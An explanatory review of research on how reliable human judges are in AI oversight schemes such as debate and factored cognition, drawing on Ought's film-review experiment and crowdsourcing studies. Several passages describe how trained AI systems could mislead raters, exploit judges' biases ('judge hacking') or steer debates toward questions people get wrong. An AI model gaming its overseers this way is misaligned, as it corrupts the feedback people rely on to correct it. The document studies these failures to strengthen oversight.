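# How reliable human judgment is in the unusual situations that AI oversight schemes create

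## What oversight schemes ask of the people in them

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgments. People compare a system's outputs and mark the better one, and training shifts the system toward the kind of output they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Their judgments become less reliable once the system knows more than they do, or works on problems too large for one person to take in. Researchers call the problem of keeping supervision accurate beyond that point scalable oversight. They propose oversight schemes, which are procedures that turn human judgments, often with AI help, into a verdict or a training signal for an AI system. Each scheme has a judge, the person whose verdict it uses. Judges see different material in different schemes, and some of it is quite unlike anything people judge in ordinary life.

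### Why supervision needs a scheme

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal comes from. The signal is algorithmic for a game like Go, which a program can score without a human judge. It is human for labeling images or driving well, because a person can demonstrate good performance or recognize it. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither do this work nor follow enough of it to judge it. Learning from outcomes instead is slow. If the question were which of two transit systems serves a city better, each new data point would take about ten years.

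Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness by itself does little harm, since anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say how. But a rater's approval is weak evidence that the work is correct on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of the next AI system.

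### One question under three schemes

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant where to go on vacation, an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Under ordinary preference rating, the assistant offers Alaska and Bali, and the person makes the familiar choice of which she likes better. The developer collects many such choices, trains a second model to predict them, and then trains the assistant to score well with that predictor. She may not know that her passport will arrive too late for Bali, and nothing in the procedure rewards the assistant for telling her. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from what people rate best. It can therefore mislead people without intending to deceive them.

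Debate adds a second AI system as an opponent in a zero-sum game. The two systems, typically copies of one model, see the question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. In the vacation case, one debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge has to recognize that the passport matters once a debater raises it, and that the reply answers the objection, but she does not have to think of the passport herself.

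The judge in a debate also has to follow rules that would seem odd in ordinary conversation. If one debater proposes Alaska, the other counters with Bali, and the first then switches to Hawaii, the first should lose, even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A single refuted point can also decide the debate while the loser's other points stand, and Irving and colleagues expect that judges may be tempted to keep believing a point that moved them. The rules are needed because the full case for an answer is a tree of every point, counterpoint and reply, and the judge sees only one branch. That branch is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their strongest moves.

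In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can do. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as any program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by checking finished answers, but a debate of polynomial length between perfect players lets it settle everything in PSPACE, the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose the debate is about how many primes lie below 2<sup>n</sup>. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent names that half. The first debater then splits it in the same way, and after n rounds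 the dispute concerns a single number. The judge has only to do some addition and test one number for primality. The result assumes that the judge gets these small steps right. For human judges, Irving and colleagues rely on a claim they regard as empirical, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

Iterated amplification relies on factored cognition, which means solving a large task by splitting it into small, mostly independent questions, each answered by someone who sees little else. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project page of a nonprofit that ran early experiments on the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy also has 100 assistants, two rounds of delegation give you 10,100 helpers, each working for no more than 15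 minutes.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, copies of the AI model stand in for the assistants. A person receives a question, writes a subquestion, gets the model's answer to it, and repeats this a fixed number of times before writing a final answer. The model then trains on the original question and that final answer, so that it can later answer alone what previously took a person and several copies. At first the model's answers are noise and the person does all the work, but as it improves, she increasingly coordinates instead. For the vacation, she might ask which documents each trip requires and how soon she could get them, what the weather is like in January, and what the flights cost. She then decides how much warmth is worth in dollars, and the model is supposed to learn such value judgments from how she combines the answers. Whoever answers the question about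 documents need not know that it concerns a vacation. A person in that position is a context-limited judge, one who sees only a piece of the larger task.

The 2018 experiments tested the training method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-written program, in place of a person, split each problem into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether humans can break down interesting real tasks.

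### Who has to find the decomposition

That gap matters because the factored cognition assumption has a demanding version and a weaker one. The demanding version is that people can themselves find a good way to split a hard question, and keep splitting the parts until each is small enough for one person. The weaker version is only that a good decomposition exists, that AI systems can find it, and that people can check its pieces once they see them. Amplification as described above needs the demanding version because a person writes the subquestions. Debate needs only the weaker one because the debaters search for the decomposition, but it requires a stronger assumption about what the debaters can do. The two versions are equivalent only if people have a practically unlimited budget for searching through every possible decomposition.

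Irving and colleagues think this difference favors debate, because debate still works when useful subquestions are superhumanly hard to think of. Debate also needs fewer rounds. With 64 possible destinations, a person who can only compare two at a time needs six rounds of comparisons to find the best, whereas in a debate one side names a destination and the other wins by naming a better one. They add that amplification can recover the advantage if developers train the model that writes the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

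Somebody still has to judge the pieces of a decomposed task, and the pieces may be no easier in kind than the whole. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, one subtask in a safety assessment is to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Existing schemes assume that a single human can give a clear and correct answer for each piece. Decomposition helps if every piece is at least easier to judge than the original task, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds for the research tasks that concern them.

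### Errors that pooling cannot remove

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Random errors vary from judge to judge, so pooling many judges reduces them. If eleven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time. Systematic errors are shared by most judges. On a question where each of the eleven has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right about 8% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further.

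*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, explains why systematic errors might not stay rare enough to tolerate. Natural questions are those people ordinarily answer, while induced questions are those a scheme puts to people once its AI systems have been trained. Suppose that people err on 1% of natural questions. If training leads the AI debaters to steer disputes into that 1%, people could be wrong nearly every time, even though their abilities haven't changed. If the scheme made each question at most ten times as frequent, the error rate could rise to at most 10%, but training debaters to win sets no such limit. Experimenters can identify the induced questions from the behavior of trained debaters, which is easier than pinning down the natural range, but they can do this only after training.

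In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, debate made the judge more accurate on average but also changed which mistakes it made. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six of the image's pixels. When the six were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time and its mistakes were scattered across the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

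### Four situations people rarely meet

The questions that oversight schemes produce for human judges can be strange in several ways. Most basically, they can be very narrow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters reduce to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either term can still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept, if she can reason reliably with words she doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy.

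The work can also be too long for one person to follow in full. A debate might run to 100 statements when the judge can hold only three in mind at a time, and in factored cognition a person may have to continue a stranger's unfinished work and hand it to someone else a few minutes later. Each step can look fine to the person checking it even when the overall result is wrong.

Oversight schemes ask people about far-fetched hypotheticals because an AI system can propose actions that nobody has taken. Irving and Askell note that the questions have to change as the system learns new kinds of action. Their standard for a right answer is also hypothetical. It is what a person would say if she had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time, and help in avoiding her own biases.

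In the last situation, material reaches the judge because people misjudge it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term "judge hacking" when an AI system learns to exploit a judge's biases. The system does not have to plan this, because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, training on human approval concentrates a system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

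### The call for experiments on people

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They reasoned that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses alike. If a judge gives up a bias once a debater exposes it, her judgment improves. But if she welcomes arguments that flatter the bias, the debaters learn to supply them and her judgment gets worse. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they called this only an intuition and did not know whether people are above it.

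One early proposal for testing debate was to have people play all the parts, because AI systems of the time could not hold a real debate. Each experiment would need a question whose true answer the experimenters knew and the judge did not, a plausible false answer, and debaters whose manner did not reveal who was lying. The debaters also had to be skilled, since clumsy liars would make honesty look stronger than it is. In one of the proposers' own informal trials, on theoretical computer science, a layperson who had been present throughout sided with the liar because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. Language models can now argue both sides, as they did in Carro and colleagues' experiments with 507 human judges, but measuring how well people judge still requires human participants.

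AISI has since renewed the call in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, asking for trials of whether raters do better with more time, with discussion, or with their answers weighted by confidence. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and expertise-limited verification. Four of these correspond roughly to the unusual situations above. Limited expertise matters most where a judge checks a narrow step in an unfamiliar field, and limited attention matters most in long chains. Weak counterfactual reasoning matters most in hypotheticals, and bias wherever a system can select for it.

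Contested values are harder to study because measuring accuracy requires ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the judge. Irving and Askell suggest a partial way around this. They cite a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and found that the chance of a reply depended on whether the name sounded White or African American. Nobody can say which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not affect the decision. Experimenters can therefore count an error whenever a judge's verdict changes with the name.

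## Judging one small step without seeing the rest

In the narrowest of these situations, a person judges one step of an argument without seeing the others. Experimenters can study this with ordinary texts, because someone who has read a whole text can check the judgments of people who have seen only part of it. Ought ran such a test and published it in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The experiment was small and exploratory, but it is still the most direct one on judges with limited context.

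### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Each trial started from a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false, and this opinion served as the ground truth. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked out quotes that undermined the case.

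Ought called the result a claim tree and showed it in three versions to judges who had not seen the review. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters each of supporting and rebutting quotes. At depth 2, the expert placed several subclaims between the claim and the text. Some judges saw a single subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true given that evidence. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

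At least four people judged each step, each giving a probability and a short explanation. Ought built 51 trees and analyzed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. These trees received 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the depth-2 versions, which averaged 4.2 steps per tree.

One false claim, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer is glad a movie's political statement reached the world despite a ban in China. The expert supported it with four subclaims: that the reviewer emphasizes the movie's political statements about Chinese history, emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the movie is spreading despite the ban. That makes five steps to judge, four that go from quotes to a subclaim and one that goes from the subclaims to the main claim.

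Ought turned the judgments into a verdict by taking a chosen percentile of the estimates for each step and calling the step valid if that percentile exceeded a threshold. It accepted the main claim only if every step was valid. Suppose the percentile is the 25th and the threshold is 50%. If the four judges of each subclaim answer 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the 25th percentile is 67.5% and those steps pass. If the judges of the last step answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5% and that step fails, so Ought rejects the main claim however well the quotes support the subclaims.

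Rejection would have been correct in this case. The reviewer was excited that the movie's artistic view of history was spreading, not its political statements, and none of the subclaims accounts for that difference. The judges in the real experiment overlooked it. Under a "reject if any step fails" rule, a single group of judges can stop a false claim by noticing an error or reject a true one by mistake.

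### How accurate the judges were

Participants could not tell true claims from false ones when they saw only the claims. At depth 0, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, it therefore searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that are accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

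| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is practically the lowest estimate, with a threshold of 23%. A tree had about 32 judgments on average, so a claim passed only if hardly any of them fell below 23%. This strictness helped because most judges were too trusting. The average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps that the experts considered false, so averaging would have let more false claims through.

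However, Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and other settings do much worse. Keeping the 1st percentile but raising the threshold to 29% gives a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.38 and an accuracy of 0.67. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision drops to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, while recall rises to 0.50. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.25 and accuracy is 0.55. Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have been right 51% of the time. The depth-0 column shows how much this kind of fitting can inflate a result. Judges at that depth had no evidence, yet precision is perfect because the search found a setting that accepted just two claims, both of which happened to be true.

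The sample is also too small for exact figures. A precision of 0.91 means that ten of eleven accepted claims were true, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 59% to nearly 100%. The interval for accuracy runs from about 55% to 82%. Both intervals are too narrow because they ignore the fitting. Judges gave 34 correct verdicts on 49 trees at depth 2, compared with 33 on 51 trees at depth 1. Some of the depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters instead of 400. Ought concluded that its results don't show whether the two depths differ.

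The experiment supports the claim that people who see a single step can pick out some bad arguments. When Ought took the 25th percentile of estimates for each step, the weakest step fell below 25% in nine trees with false claims and in only one with a true claim. But factored cognition also needs accuracy to hold steady or improve as the pieces get smaller, and the data don't show whether it does. The results also don't extend to claims in general, because the employee who wrote each claim also wrote its tree and was told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Many participants judged several steps of one tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded judgments from people who reported that earlier steps had influenced them.

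### Missing evidence and missing context

Ought examined individual trees to find out what had gone wrong, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims passed at this setting. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. Eight also contained steps that were still complicated, so judges had to weigh fine points of wording or the exact relation between a quote and a rebuttal. The two problems combine in the Chinese film example. Each subclaim is close to the main claim, and it takes careful reading to see that none of them includes what the reviewer was glad about. The second expert could see this but could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no sentence in the review mentions what the subclaims omit.

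People overlook gaps like this in ordinary decisions too. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 participants a hypothetical scenario. One group read all the relevant information and another read about half of it. People with half the information tended to assume they had enough. The paper's explanation is that people rarely stop to consider what they might be missing. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* calls the same tendency omission neglect and reports that a cue can correct it, but someone who knows that something is missing has to give the cue. A context-limited judge has an added difficulty. She knows that most of the text is hidden, but she is asked how likely the claim is given these quotes, so she may treat missing information as part of the exercise.

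The other main reason false claims were accepted was that some quotes support a claim on their own but not in context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Both "kids" and "brats" could refer to teenagers, but the reviewer means immature people in their twenties. Several remarks in the review make this clear, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate, but they are scattered and hard to condense into a short quote.

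Ought expressed the pattern in probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quote and t the full text. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim is more likely than not given only the quote, but very unlikely given the whole review. Quotes were limited to 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough to correct the false impression, but in other cases the necessary context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

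A judge who gives the high-school claim 65% based on those two quotes has made a reasonable mistake. The error about the Chinese film was different, because judges could have caught the gap by reading the subclaims more closely, and pooling their judgments might help if some of them do. Neither closer reading nor pooling helps with the activists, because every judge sees the same two quotes and draws the same conclusion. This systematic error comes from the way the scheme cut up the text. Showing judges very little can protect them from manipulation, but it can also cause errors like this one.

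Lost context also led judges to reject true claims. Ought's judges rejected twelve at the same setting, and in six cases the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. One film review recounted the main character's miserable encounters with a racist patient, a driver belching smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. No single sentence is strong evidence of the film's quality, though the paragraph as a whole is favorable. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees also contributed substantially in eight of the twelve cases.

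Research on translation has found a similar loss among professionals. In 2018, one group reported that a machine translated Chinese news into English as well as human translators did, based on ratings of single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked experienced translators to compare the human and machine versions, both as isolated sentences in random order and as whole articles. Leaving out ties, the translators judged that the human version conveyed the source better in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons, which is not a significant difference, and in 104 of 178 article comparisons, which is. In one article the machine had translated an app's name in three different ways, which readers could not notice from any single sentence.

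*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation (2020)* gives another example, in which a machine translation called an event the "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A rater who sees only that sentence has little reason to mark it down, especially without the Chinese original, but the preceding sentence gives the festival a different name.

In Läubli and colleagues' study, only four translators judged adequacy, agreement between raters was low, and the researchers assumed that the human translations really were better. Machine translation has also changed greatly since 2018. The study is still relevant because skilled raters, comparing the same translations, reached a different verdict when they could see how the sentences fitted together.

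Missing context can also make judges disagree. *Contextualized Evaluations (2024)* had people and language models evaluate answers to vague questions, with and without details about what the questioner wanted. The details raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points. Some of the wide disagreement among Ought's judges may have had the same cause, since each had to guess at the rest of the review.

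In AI safety research, someone judging one piece of evidence may not see the rest. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some reason to think the next AI system is not scheming, but that all depend on the same assumption about how such systems behave. A judge who sees one paper could assess it correctly and still not know that the other nine would fail with it if the assumption were false. Anyone who then combines ten favorable verdicts as if they were independent will be overconfident. A claim tree built as a strict deduction avoids this problem, because the last judge only has to decide whether the conclusion follows.

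### Choosing and combining the pieces

Ought's experts split up the arguments, and the judges received the pieces. In amplification, the person who answers a question also has to split it into pieces. Psychologists have studied how people do this when a problem is too large to hold in mind.

People seem to choose subgoals based on how much thinking they save. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, had 806 people learn their way around small networks of eight locations and then name a place they would visit on the way from one location to another. The best predictor of their choices was how often a location lay on the shortest routes between other locations. Similarly, someone walking from work to the post office might head first for a familiar café because the route from there is easier to work out. This is sensible planning,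 but even if a subgoal saves the planner effort, someone else may not be able to judge it without seeing the rest of the plan.

The order of the pieces also matters, as does being able to see earlier results. Cheyette, Chen and colleagues studied Minesweeper, a puzzle in which numbers on a grid show how many neighboring squares hide mines (*Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, 2025). In their first experiment, they told 114 people which square to solve next. One order kept the amount to remember low and the other made it high. After each answer, participants learned whether the square held a mine, but only some could still see these results later. People given the harder order started out less accurate, but improved during the game if the solved squares stayed visible. When earlier results were hidden, accuracy was not significantly different at the start of a game, but it declined as there was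 more to remember.

Oversight schemes can put easier steps first, and they can attach notes to a step that give earlier verdicts, much as a Minesweeper board displays solved squares. Relay experiments, in which people take over one another's unfinished work, rely on such notes. But a context-limited judge has little time to read, and each note takes up some of it.

When people choose what order to solve problems in, they tend to stay with ones they can manage. In a second Minesweeper experiment, 55 participants averaged 92% accuracy while seeing only a three-by-three window of the board, which they moved with the mouse. Their behavior fitted a model in which a person has about 14 bits of memory, keeps track of how much they are forgetting, and abandons a line of reasoning when it grows too complicated. Cheyette and colleagues found that models assuming either unlimited memory or no awareness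 of forgetting fitted much worse.

This caution may have a drawback. In a follow-up study, *Self-directed gameplay reveals common and divergent patterns in human problem-solving*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues analyzed 85,919 games played by 2,258 users of a public puzzle website. Most players avoided complex subproblems even when solving them would have revealed more about the rest of the puzzle, though the fastest solvers avoided them less. If people who break down research questions behave the same way, they may ask the easiest subquestions and skip the decisive one. That would favor schemes in which an AI system breaks down the question and people only check the breakdown.

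Solving problems well also involves going back to earlier steps. Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, asked people to follow a ball that moved unseen through a maze, using sounds that marked when it reached each of two junctions. According to MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025), the roughly 150 volunteers usually guessed the first turn and continued from there. If a later sound came at the wrong time for that guess, they sometimes revised it, depending on how much they trusted their memory of the earlier sounds. But the Ought judge who assessed the last step had to take the subclaims as true, and could not send one back because it fitted badly with the others.

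People also simplify as they go. In *Decision prioritization and causal reasoning in decision hierarchies* (Zylberberg, 2021), participants searching for a target in a tree of decisions settled each branch one way or the other instead of carrying their uncertainty forward. Ought's threshold also discards uncertainty, by design, since a step at 51% and a step at 99% both count as valid.

People adjust their effort to what a problem demands when they can see all of it. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) analyzed how 65 people solved path-finding puzzles on fully visible grids, and found that they tended to plan only as many subgoals ahead as each puzzle required. A judge who sees only one step of a larger argument has no comparable way to tell how much depends on that step.

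Combining finished pieces may be the easiest part, at least for simple factual questions. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, recruited 40 crowd workers to answer questions that require more than one fact, such as where the 40th president of the United States was born. They measured five tasks separately:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer the whole question from a set of passages | 80.2% |
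| Split the question into simple ones | 78.2% |
| Answer a simple question from the passages | 84.1% |
| Combine given answers into a final one | 97.3% |
| Say whether a question needs one fact or several | 67.9% |

The 97.3% comes from people who saw the original question, every subquestion and the answer to each, so they had all the information they needed and didn't have to look for gaps. Ought's judges faced a harder version of this task when they had to decide whether a set of subclaims established a claim. The most common mistake in splitting questions was to leave out the question that joins the parts, such as which of two dates is earlier. A typical mistake in answering from passages was to answer "who" when the question was "when". The low score on the last task is more worrying for schemes that let people decide when to delegate, because guessing would have scored 50% and these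 participants had just worked through many examples. But Su and colleagues did not pass one person's output to another, so their figures don't show how accurate a complete factored procedure would be.

### Would larger trees and better rebuttals help?

Ought's researchers thought most of the errors were fixable. Larger trees would allow simpler steps and leave room for indirect evidence. Judges could get practice and feedback, and rebuttals could be treated as claims with their own supporting quotes and rebuttals. The researchers expected a depth-5 tree to settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree, and hoped that untrained judges could eventually spot-check arguments in fields they knew nothing about. They had not tried any of these changes and did not claim to know that they would work.

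Freer rebuttals look the most promising because they address both of the main errors directly. A rebutter could have written that the activists are adults and quoted the remark about the college graduate. For the Chinese film, the rebutter could have pointed out that no subclaim says the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. Research on omission neglect suggests that people need this kind of cue. But someone also has to judge the rebuttal, and a dishonest rebutter could use the same freedom to cast doubt on a sound step. Under a rule that rejects a claim if any step fails, persuading the judge to doubt one sound step would be enough to get the whole claim rejected.

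The case for larger trees is weaker. Splitting a complicated step should make each part easier to judge, but each split can also lose context, and the comparison of depths 1 and 2 does not show which effect is stronger. Players on the puzzle website did search more efficiently with practice, but they were solving logic puzzles with definite solutions. A judge of real arguments would get comparable feedback only on practice cases with known answers.

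No published experiment appears to have repeated Ought's design with human judges and deeper trees, systematic training or rebuttals in the form of claims. By 2022, Ought's work on factored cognition had moved to language models, according to posts by Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought. Debate experiments let the debaters rebut freely, but their judges usually read the whole exchange before deciding. In the nearest recent trial, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an AI system split questions and gave people the parts it was unsure of. This helped with questions that separate into independent parts but not with detecting deception. Participants saw the full breakdown with the system's proposed answers, so they were not context-limited judges.

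## Passing work from person to person

In Ought's film-review experiment, an expert prepared every step in advance, and no judge had to build on another judge's work. Factored cognition usually requires this. One person's answer, including any mistakes, becomes part of another person's material. The two never talk, so the first person has to write down everything the second needs to know.

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied this arrangement since about 2010. Many of their experiments used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks, often for a few cents each. The work was ordinary, such as editing a paragraph or writing a short article, but the researchers divided it much as one would in factored cognition.

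### Splitting up a piece of writing

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a word processor that sends paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. The paper's rule of thumb is that about 30% of the results of open-ended tasks like these are poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One, asked to proofread an error-filled paragraph about *Of Mice and Men*, inserted a single character. Others did too much, such as one who replaced an adjective with ten synonyms and left the sentence ungrammatical. Workers also introduced new errors, such as calling the novel a movie.

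Soylent divides each job into three stages with different workers. In the Find stage of a shortening job, up to ten people mark passages that could be shorter, and a passage goes forward if at least 20% of them agree on it. In the Fix stage, up to five others see that passage highlighted in its paragraph and rewrite it. In the Verify stage, up to five more people vote to remove rewrites that contain language errors or change the meaning. Nobody votes on their own work. Soylent separates finding from fixing because a lazy worker who does both will fix only the easiest mistake.

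Bernstein and colleagues checked the grammar of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, and compared it with what the Verify workers decided:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Verify workers kept it | 74 | 18 |
| Verify workers removed it | 15 | 19 |

Voting lowered the share of ungrammatical suggestions from 29% to 20%. The voters missed about half of the bad suggestions and threw out 17% of the good ones.

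Verification worked better in proofreading, where voters picked the best correction instead of flagging bad ones. Of 62 suggested corrections, 28 were ungrammatical, yet the system fixed 29 of the 33 errors it had flagged. It failed to flag another 16, so it fixed 59% of all errors in the texts. Bernstein and colleagues took this as a sign that workers are much better at verifying than at writing, but their own shortening results make that less certain. A voter who can't spot every bad correction may still recognize one good one among several, so the form of the question may explain part of the difference between the two tasks.

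Some mistakes came from dividing the work. A sentence in a technical text listed two items, each followed by a term in parentheses. Two workers each shortened one item. One cut the term in parentheses and the other cut the main phrase, so the items no longer matched. Each edit made sense to the worker who made it, but neither could predict what the other would do.

Instructions also lost some of their content when passed from one person to another. In a separate test, users wrote their own requests to workers, who understood them and made a good-faith effort 88% of the time. About 71% of the results had no errors. Workers often misunderstood requests that had two parts. For example, when asked for a picture and proof that its license allowed reuse, some workers found only a picture.

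Bernstein and colleagues did not have single workers do the whole job, so their results don't show whether three stages are better than one careful editor. CrowdForge, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, was compared with single workers doing the whole job. For an encyclopedia article on New York City, one CrowdForge worker wrote an outline, others each supplied a fact for one of its headings, and others turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. The paragraphs were then joined without further editing.

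Five articles made this way took an average of 36 small tasks and cost $3.26 each. The researchers also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. New workers rated every article on a five-point scale for its use of facts, language and structure, and for how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01, the individual ones 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia entry 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality.

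The group articles had a small advantage, at the edge of statistical significance, in a sample of 13 articles. They were also about two-thirds longer, which may have impressed the raters. The ratings measured readers' impressions, which are only weak evidence that an article's facts were right.

The outline was the weak point, because a single worker wrote it and everything else depended on it. A bad outline hurt one article throughout. The researchers then tried to fix this by merging outlines for an article on an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Twenty workers each wrote an outline, and each of 20 merged outlines combined elements from three of the originals, with nothing new added. In paired comparisons, raters chose the merged outline 61% of the time. Raters preferred seven of the original outlines in 35% or fewer of the comparisons that included them, but none of the merged outlines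 did that badly.

A harder job was to turn a scientific paper into a news story. The paper described an artificial music market in which social influence helped determine which songs became popular. Workers given the whole paper could not pick out its most important finding, so the researchers gave them the abstract and an example from another story. Experts, including a journalist and the paper's first author, rated the workers' 16 opening paragraphs from 1.25 to 6.25 on a seven-point scale. None of the paragraphs mentioned the finding that success was highly unpredictable. The division of labor may not be the cause, since the paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed the same point.

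CrowdForge's users decided in advance what kinds of steps a job would have. Turkomatic, a system that Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented in 2012, let workers decide this themselves. A worker could either do a task or split it into smaller ones, and other workers then faced the same choice with each piece. The crowd's unsupervised plans were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when the person who requested the work could watch the plan develop and correct it. Amplification needs people who can find good decompositions themselves. On this evidence, people do this better when someone who knows the purpose of the whole job supervises them, and a context-limited worker doesn't have that help.

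Designers of AI systems have since borrowed these methods. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to help designers build chains of language-model calls. Both crowdsourcing workflows and these chains use redundancy, in which several workers or calls attempt the same piece of work.

### Small pieces without a handover

Dividing a task can reduce mistakes even when one person does all the pieces. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) assigned each of 110 people one of three kinds of task: adding up a receipt with ten items, sorting seven lines of text by how many odd numbers each contained, or transcribing about 30 seconds of audio. Every participant did the task both whole and in pieces. Working in pieces meant adding one item at a time to a running total for the receipt, and comparing two lines at a time for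 the sorting task.

People made fewer errors on all three kinds of task when the work was split into pieces. Using a statistical model, Cheng and colleagues estimated that the share of wrong receipt totals fell from about 10% to about 5%. Adding and sorting took longer in pieces because participants had more to enter. Transcription did not take significantly longer, probably because people who received the whole recording also paused it every few seconds. On average, 77% of participants preferred the small tasks. Interruptions also seemed to slow people down less when the work was in pieces, though the evidence was weak.

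These results are encouraging for factored cognition, but the same person did every piece, so nobody had to explain anything to anyone else. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the small tasks helped by showing on screen some of what people otherwise keep in their heads, such as the running total. That total would also be ideal to hand to another person, because it is a single number that contains everything the next step needs. A half-finished assessment of whether an AI system is safe has no such summary.

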